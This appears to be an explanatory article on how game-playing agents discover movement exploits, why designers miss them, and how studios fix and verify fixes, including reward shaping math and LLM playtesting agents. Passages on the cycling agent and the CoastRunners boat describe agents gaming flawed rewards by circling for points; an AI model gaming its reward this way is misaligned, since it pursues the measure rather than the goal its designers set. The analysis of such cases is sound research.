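OpenAI's researchers expected their hide-and-seek agents to hide, chase and build forts, but not to surf on boxes, Quanta Magazine reported. There are several plausible reasons for such surprises, though each fits only some of the cases. A game allows more combinations of moves than anyone can try, and people bring expectations about how to play it. Agents also practise for much longer than testers do. Designers tend to check whether a mechanic does its job without checking what else it does.

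### Mechanics combine

The 9 actions and 11 directions in Roller Champions gave agents 99 choices per decision. Three decisions in a row take less than a second at Unity's default update rate and allow 99³ = 970,299 sequences. A tester who tried one sequence per second would need about 270 hours to try them all. The outcome of each may also depend on where the opponents are and who has the ball. A tenth action would raise the number of sequences by 37 percent.

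The count includes impossible moves, such as throwing the ball without having it. Action masking removed these before the agent chose. If masking ruled out half the choices at each of the three decisions, only an eighth of the sequences would remain. Many of those would do nearly the same thing, for example when the ball and the goal are in the same direction.

Box surfing fits this explanation well, because the ramp, the box and the grab action cause no trouble alone, but the Draft does not fit, because it was a single speed bonus. The Dodge Dive, the combination that stood out in Iskander and colleagues' data, was too weak.

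### People expect games to work in familiar ways

People look at a new game and guess its goal and rules. To measure how much this helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). They also made versions in which players' prior knowledge was less useful, but the goal and the shortest route stayed the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but did not explain the goal.

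| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space has textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
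| Objects look like plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the visual cues made the game take about 11 times as long on average. The true figure may be higher, because many players gave up before finishing. The researchers also had to raise players' pay from $1 to $2.25.

An agent trained from scratch has no such knowledge to lose. The full game was too hard for the agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller version. It did about equally well when they disguised the objects, added decoys or disguised the empty space. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network inherently tends to treat similar images alike. These results are averages over only the training runs that succeeded.

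The main experiment shows that people rely on their expectations, which usually help. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how expectations can make people miss rewards. Its screen contained a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

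The wall without a collision mesh in Electronic Arts' test map is a similar case. But testers, unlike the players in the princess game, walk into walls as part of their job.

Strafe jumping is a counterexample, because people found it even though nothing about a running character suggests that hopping and turning will make it faster. Experience can even help people find faults. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes how speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, try tricks that have caused glitches in other games, because games often share engines and code.

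An example of ordinary play can also keep automated players from finding faster routes. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents write out every button press for a level, receive the result and revise the list, 200 times in all. On a level of the platform game SuperTux, agents that started with a slow but working route of 9,498 frames hardly improved it, reaching 8,412 frames at best. Without the example, five of six models finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames, and the sixth never reached the goal.

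### Agents practise for longer

With more attempts, the agents found faster alternatives to the slow route. When Fujinuma and colleagues let them test up to 200 versions before each revision, all four models in this comparison cut their times from the same 9,498 frames to between 1,847 and 2,228. The best was within 7 percent of the human record. On a level of Super Mario Land, one model came within 3 percent of the record after testing 220,000 versions in about 114 hours. A person playing without a break would need more than three months to make that many attempts, if each lasted as long as the best one.

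Reinforcement learning often involves even more repetition. GT Sophy drove for more than 45,000 hours, and box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes. At one minute per episode, people would need more than 700 years to play that many. Agents also don't get bored or tired, so they can repeat a dull or very precise move until it works.

An agent could easily find the reversing Dodge in Roller Champions by chance, without any of this. Long training can even make exploits harder to find, because it narrows an agent's behaviour. Iskander and colleagues found that their agents were more predictable after 60 million training steps than after 30 to 40 million. Twenty ordinary training runs in NHL 26 produced only two ways to score.

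### A mechanic can do its job and still have side effects

Quake's speed limit works when a player runs in a straight line, which is the obvious way to check it, but not when they jump and turn. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin point out that nobody wrote a rule for strafe jumping, so a designer reviewing the game's list of mechanics would not have found it there.

Side effects are also hard to predict because so much else depends on the movement code. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin argue that a modern engine is so complex that even its lead programmer can't always tell what a small change will do. The programmers of Return to Castle Wolfenstein seem to have been cautious for this reason, since they usually signed their changes to id's engine code but left no signatures in the files they had written themselves.

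The goalie in NHL 26 does not fit this explanation. Its job is to stop shots, and the exploits are situations in which it fails to. A designer who checked only that job would be testing the behavior that fails, but would still have a huge number of approaches and shots to check.

### People found many of the exploits first

People noticed several of these exploits themselves, so the cases are weaker evidence than they may seem that human testers miss exploits. Players discovered strafe jumping long before anyone trained an agent to do it, and playtesters had already found the six NHL 26 exploits that matched the agents' strategies. A guide to the Roller Champions demo recommended the Dodge for turning. In Gran Turismo, skilled human drivers noticed that the agents had learned to ram.

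Box surfing surprised the designers of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, but they built the game for AI agents, so the exploit is weak evidence of what playtesters would miss. The Electronic Arts researchers removed the wall's collision mesh from their test map themselves, so they already knew about that flaw.

The cases therefore show fairly well that designers fail to foresee exploits, but they don't show that testers fail to find them. They are also a biased sample, because researchers write about the exploits that agents found and can't list the ones that both agents and testers missed.

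Exploits are harder for designers to catch than for testers, because designers have to imagine them from the rules instead of seeing them happen. For example, when Fuchs and colleagues built RAID, their search method for NHL 26, they did not foresee that agents could score without shooting.

Testers can also notice a trick but not think it worth reporting. Cook and colleagues note that testing mostly looks for errors that affect players' experience, while a glitch that helps a speedrunner may seem harmless. Even speedrunners don't always see immediately how a glitch could be useful.

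### What millions of players can find

A released game gets far more hours of play than any test team can provide. Suppose a trick turns up by chance once in every million hours. Testers who play for 100,000 hours have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while a million players who play for ten hours each will see it about ten times. Testers also play many unfinished versions of the game, so they spend some of their hours on rules that later change.

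A million people could match the amount of practice behind box surfing if each played 380 rounds, which would take a little over six hours at one minute per round. But the hide-and-seek agents in the main experiments shared one policy, so what one learned was available to all. Human players have to discover a trick themselves or hear about it from someone else.

Speedrunners are well organised for finding exploits. Their main website has 2.4 million registered users, according to Cook and colleagues. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that in March 2026 a casual player posted a clip of the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2, also known as The Lost Levels, crashing. Speedrunners studied the crash and worked out how to run their own code inside the original Super Mario Bros., which lets them skip to the ending. Kotaku adds that the trick requires pixel-perfect inputs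 and is still slower than finishing the game normally.

This glitch shows how one player's accident can become a discovery once experts study it, though it is not a movement exploit. It also shows how long a huge audience can miss something. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) points out that the game was more than 40 years old by then.

Human players are also still much better than language-model agents at longer games. The best agent that Fujinuma and colleagues tested took about four times as many frames as the human record to reach the first gym badge in Pokémon, although stronger models have appeared since.

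### Rediscovering a trick in Celeste

Cook and colleagues tested whether an automated player could rediscover a known speedrunning trick, the *spike jump*. They used a training version of Celeste Classic, a 2015 platform game popular with speedrunners. Spikes in the game kill only a player who is moving towards them, so a player can jump up through them from below, touch the floor, regain the ability to dash in mid-air and jump again.

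The program generated random button presses, played them on a level made for practising the spike jump and scored the result. To keep the search simple, it added inputs only on every fifth frame. It did no learning, but it found the jump after what Cook and colleagues call a short series of runs. So some tricks can be found without long practice or a clever agent, at least when the search starts in the right place.

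They tested only the spike jump, so the experiment can't show which other tricks an automated player would miss. Cook and colleagues argue, without testing it, that the way researchers usually set up agents would keep them from finding some tricks. For example, speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame-rate limit in the settings menu several times during a run, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent with access to such a menu.

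Other tricks need a button press on one exact frame. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames per second, but agents in a Mario competition could act only 25 times per second. The random search in Celeste had a similar limit. A program limited this way can perform a one-frame trick only if it happens to be allowed to act on that frame, whereas it always has a chance to press the button in time for a trick that works on any of five consecutive frames. The agents in Roller Champions and NHL 26 acted no more often, and would probably miss many one-frame tricks. A person can press a button on any frame, though few people can reliably hit an exact one.

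Finding an unknown trick is harder than rediscovering a known one, because once a program has one way to cross the spikes, nothing pushes it to find another. Cook and colleagues note that the spike jump is hard to forbid because the same trick can appear with different timing or with useless button presses mixed in. RAID avoids this problem in hockey by comparing only the type and position of each shot, but a route through a platform level has no equally obvious summary. Cook and colleagues suggest accepting only solutions that are faster than the spike jump, or giving the program situations nobody knows how to beat.

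## How exploits are removed and how the fix is checked

A studio that has found a movement exploit can change the game, change the agent or do nothing. Only a change to the game affects human players, because the agent's reward and controls are part of the training setup.

| What developers change | What it repairs | Example | Can people still use the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic | A rule that permits an unwanted movement | The side-stepping Dodge in Roller Champions | Not in its old form |
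| A constant | A bonus, delay or limit of the wrong size | The weaker Draft | Perhaps, for a smaller gain |
| The physics code | A calculation that produces unintended motion | The acceleration rule that id wrote for Quake III and switched off | Not if the correction covers every case |
| The agent's reward | Reward for the wrong behaviour | The collision penalties in Gran Turismo | Yes |
| The agent's actions | Inputs that are useless in training or unfair to people | The smoothed stick movements in NHL 26 | Yes |
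| Nothing | Nothing | Strafe jumping | Yes |

Redesigning a mechanic is the most direct repair, but the mechanic usually has good uses that the new version must keep. Changing a constant is quicker and easier to undo. It works only if the new value makes the exploit worth less than ordinary play, and a later change to another constant can make the exploit worthwhile again.

Correcting the physics code can remove many related exploits at once, but it is also the riskiest change because everything else that moves depends on the same code. id Software rejected its own correction because the change made ordinary running feel worse.

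Changing the reward is the right fix when the game's rules are sound but the training doesn't reflect them. For example, racing stewards already forbade ramming, so Sony AI only had to correct the reward. By contrast, penalizing Ubisoft's agents for reversing with the old Dodge would have stopped them from using the exploit, but human players could still have used it, and the agents could no longer have detected it.

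Restricting the agent's actions has the same weakness. If developers stop only the agent from dodging near the goal line, people can still do it. Building the restriction into the game, so that it also applies to people, changes the mechanic.

Leaving an exploit in the game can be sensible if players enjoy the technique or if every known fix would do more damage than the exploit.

### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

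A faulty shaping reward can be fixed with a method that has a mathematical guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

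Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$, and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent that goes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}$ and returns to $s_0$ receives

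$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{n-1})] = 0$$

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the potentials cancel. Similarly, a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended.

With discounting, the payments around a loop need not add up to exactly zero, but most of the terms still cancel. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add

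$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

to the return. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the first term on the right shrinks to nothing over an endless run if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Researchers call this result *policy invariance*.

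If an episode can end, the designer also has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, in a race where the potential is the distance covered, an agent that crashed near the finish and ended the episode would keep the reward for getting there.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) clarifies a guarantee that is commonly misunderstood. No policy can raise its total reward by looping, but single moves around a loop can still earn a positive extra reward.

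Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the game.

### A boat on a looping track

In a simple example, a boat starts at a dock, passes two targets, and then either crosses the finish line or returns to the dock. Each of these moves takes one step. Finishing earns 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer could give a fixed bonus of 1 each time the boat reaches a target, or could instead use potentials of 0 at the dock, 1 at the first target, 2 at the second and 0 at the finish. The table leaves out the 10 for finishing.

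| Move | Fixed bonus | Potential-based, no discount | Potential-based, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dock to first target | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| First target to second | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Second target back to dock | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Second target to finish | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With the fixed bonus and no discount, every lap adds 2, so another lap is always worth more than finishing now. Discounting does not solve the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going straight to the finish is worth

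$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \times 10 \approx 11.8$$

while circling forever is worth

$$\frac{1 + 0.99}{1 - 0.99^3} \approx 67.0$$

With potential-based rewards, circling from the dock is worth 0, with or without the discount. Going straight to the finish at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth $0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.99^2 \times (10-2) \approx 9.80$, exactly the same as with no extra reward. A lap before finishing lowers this to about 9.51, because the agent receives the reward of 10 three steps later.

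Now suppose the track also has a flawed rule, because a missing wall lets the boat move from the dock to the finish in one step. The shortcut is worth 10 and the proper route 9.80. The dock and the finish both have a potential of 0, so the shaping adds nothing to the shortcut, which remains the best policy. No other choice of potentials would help, because the method preserves whichever policy was best without shaping, so someone has to put the wall back to close the shortcut.

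For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't repair a flawed main reward. OpenAI trained its CoastRunners boat on the game's score, which rewarded hitting targets, so adding a potential would have left circling as rewarding as before. OpenAI would have had to remove the reward for targets, reward finishing instead, and then use a potential to guide the boat along the course.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed either, and a poor potential can slow learning. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. In one example, an agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point of reward per step and moves in its chosen direction about 80 percent of the time. A suitable potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Bahrpeyma describes experiments with neural networks in which adding the same constant to every potential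 measurably changed how well the shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

### Six steps for checking a fix

Whatever the developers change, they need to find out whether the exploit has gone. A careful check has six steps:

1. Reproduce the exploit in the current version of the game, and save the starting state, the inputs and the agent.
2. Change the game, preferably one thing at a time.
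3. Try the old route again.
4. Train new agents in the changed game, with several seeds.
5. Compare how often agents use the move and how often they win, before and after the change.
6. Look for side effects.

If a tester hasn't reproduced the exploit before the fix, failing to perform it afterward doesn't show that the fix worked, because the tester may never have been able to perform it. The game's version also matters, because an old copy, like the copy of NHL 26 that Fuchs and colleagues used, may still contain exploits that developers have since fixed.

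Developers can train new agents from scratch or continue training the old ones. An old agent has already learned the exploit, so it may quickly find a slightly different way to perform it, while a new agent is more likely to find something else, including an exploit that the fix created.

Counts of actions have to be specific. For the Dodge, the useful count is the number of dodges that reverse the skater's direction.

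Win rates from self-play don't measure a move's advantage, because both teams use the same policy and each wins about half the time, however strong the move is. One solution is to train some agents without the move and match them against agents that have it. Suppose the agents with the move win 65 percent of matches before a fix and 51 percent after it (invented figures). The fix has removed most or all of the advantage. With 400 matches, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a small advantage could remain.

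A fix's side effects are the hardest to check because they can appear anywhere, but developers can at least start with the code they changed. The agent built by Adaikkappan and colleagues tries to make the game execute a chosen function, so a tester could direct it at each function the fix touched. An earlier system, SMART, uses a language model to read the code changes and guide learning agents towards the affected parts of the game. Neither method can test whether the character's running still feels right to a player. Luo and colleagues note that automated and human playtesters can expose different faults, which is a good reason to use both.

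### How many clean runs are enough?

Developers can test a fix by training a new agent and seeing whether it finds the exploit again. If it does, the fix has failed. Not finding the exploit is much weaker evidence that the fix worked, because training might have missed it even in the old version.

Nine of the 20 ordinary training runs on NHL 26 led to the same type of shot. Suppose that shot was an exploit, so a run had a 45 percent chance of finding it. If a fix does nothing, the chance that $n$ runs in a row all miss the exploit is

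$$(1 - 0.45)^n = 0.55^n$$

A single run misses the exploit 55 percent of the time. Five runs all miss it 5.03 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent limit, and six runs all miss it 2.8 percent of the time, so developers need six runs that don't find the exploit. At the speeds Fuchs and colleagues report, six runs would take about 1.5 to 15 hours on one computer.

Rarer exploits need many more runs:

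| Chance of finding the exploit in one run | Clean runs needed |
|---:|---:|
| 45% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Each run therefore needs its own seed and a newly initialised network. Six agents that continue from the same partly trained network could share a habit that keeps them away from the exploit, and their runs would then provide little more evidence than one run.

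The 45 percent figure comes from nine successes in 20 runs, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 26 to 66 percent. If the true rate were 26 percent, developers would need ten clean runs.

A failed fix can also change how often agents learn the exploit in training, which is a more serious problem. The two types of shot in the NHL 26 runs were probably about equally good. Suppose a fix lowers the exploit's success rate from 90 to 80 percent (again invented figures) and leaves the other shot at 90. Almost every new agent would then learn the other shot. The exploit would seem to be gone after twenty clean runs, but a person could still score with it four times out of five.

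A second RAID search that does not find the exploit does not prove that the fix worked either, because RAID's lists vary from one search to the next. A tester could make the check stricter by starting RAID with a list of every known strategy except the suspected exploit. The new agent would then earn no reward for the usual shots, so it would be more likely to use the exploit if it still worked. The agent could still miss it, but each search that did not find it would be stronger evidence that the fix worked. Fuchs and colleagues do not report trying this.

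### Why an old agent's failure is weak evidence

Developers could instead run the old agent in the changed game. It has already learned the exploit, so they wouldn't need to wait for a new agent to find it. If the old agent still succeeds, the fix has failed. But if it fails, the exploit may still work. Fuchs and colleagues explain that a trained agent fits the game's exact behaviour so closely that a slight change in the goalie can disrupt it.

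This effect can be strong in Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations made the game easier or changed only its appearance. One variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopped all the cars. One variation of Space Invaders moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels. Every type of agent tested scored substantially lower across the variations overall, although one still outscored expert humans on average. The 128 people in a study the researchers ran adapted far better than the agents.

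The table-tennis game Pong shows how such a failure can happen. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle normally follows the ball's height, so an agent can learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agent lost this cue, although the ball was no harder to hit.

A hockey agent could fail for the same reason. Suppose it begins its shot when the goalie shifts to the left, and an update makes the goalie shift slightly later. The agent's timing is now wrong, but a person who waits a moment longer may still score.

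Retraining usually restores the lost skill. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same set of modified games, found that agents trained on the changed versions consistently learned to handle them. An old agent's failure in a changed game therefore shows only that its exact behaviour no longer works. Testing the old agent on ordinary play in the changed game is a useful control. If it also skates into walls or loses the puck, the change has disrupted its play in general, and its failure is little evidence about the exploit.

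Replaying recorded button presses is even more fragile, because a recording can't respond to changes. If a skater comes out of one move half a metre further along, every later input happens in the wrong place. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that playtesters still have to imitate the old strategy themselves. A person can adjust the timing and angle, but a recording or an old agent can't be relied on to do so.

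### Buddy: language models that play, report and write tests

Language models can now do part of this work for slower kinds of play. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, a system that Riot Games presented in November 2026. Buddy connects an ordinary language model to a game through a set of commands and needs no training. Maniar and Banatt tested it on Dogwood, an unpublished fantasy role-playing game, so that the models could not have read a walkthrough online.

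Buddy works in two stages. In the first, the model receives a goal such as "win the game" and pursues it by exploring, talking to characters and completing quests. When something seems wrong, it reports the expected result, the actual result and whether the problem stops it from continuing. In the second stage, a coding model converts a successful run into a repeatable test.

The test is a *hierarchical task network*, a tree that divides a goal into smaller tasks. Each task has a condition that marks it as complete and one or more ways of doing it. The coding model runs the test and repairs whatever fails until the test reaches the goal. After that, the test can run without a language model. One such test completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes, while the successful runs in the main benchmark took between 22 and 155 minutes. In those runs, the player could not die and won every fight instantly.

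These tests check the game's state after each action and use it to choose the next one, so they should keep working after small changes more reliably than recorded button presses do. Some early versions still failed because they relied on the recorded positions of characters who move around. A studio could run the tests after every fix to check that its quests still work.

To measure how well agents find bugs, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 groups of quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. The agents could not see the source code or the list of bugs. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the agents' reports against the list, the code and the record of play.

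| Model | Planted bugs found | Reports | Reports confirmed | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |

The reports were very reliable, and the bugs that nobody had designed for the test are especially good evidence that Buddy is useful. The comparison between models is less fair, because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial while the other two had 30, and Sol judged its own reports as well as its competitors'.

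Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, or about 35 percent. Three clean runs would bring the chance of missing a bug below 5 percent if misses were independent, but they probably aren't, since a model may miss the same kind of fault every time.

The planted bugs included missing characters, misleading directions and quests that interfered with one another, but the benchmark had no category for movement exploits. Buddy's controls are also poorly suited to finding them. The model gives commands such as "go to this place" or "talk to this character", and the game's own code chooses the path and moves the player, so the model does not decide when to jump or which way to face in mid-air. In one successful run, GPT-6 Astra issued 240 commands in 28.4 minutes, or about one every seven seconds, an interval in which Quake III updates its movement almost 900 times.

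The converted tests use the same high-level commands, so in a game like Quake they would pass whether or not strafe jumping worked. Maniar and Banatt acknowledge that Lumine, which plays through the keyboard and mouse, is better for testing games where fast timing matters, but it needs a specially trained model. Buddy's software can also operate a keyboard and mouse, although Riot switched this off for the Dogwood runs.

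Faster controls would not be enough, because the agents mainly report difficulties they meet while pursuing a goal, such as when one got stuck between a cart and a rock. An agent that found a faster way to travel would have no difficulty to report, so its instructions would also have to ask it to report anything that worked too well.
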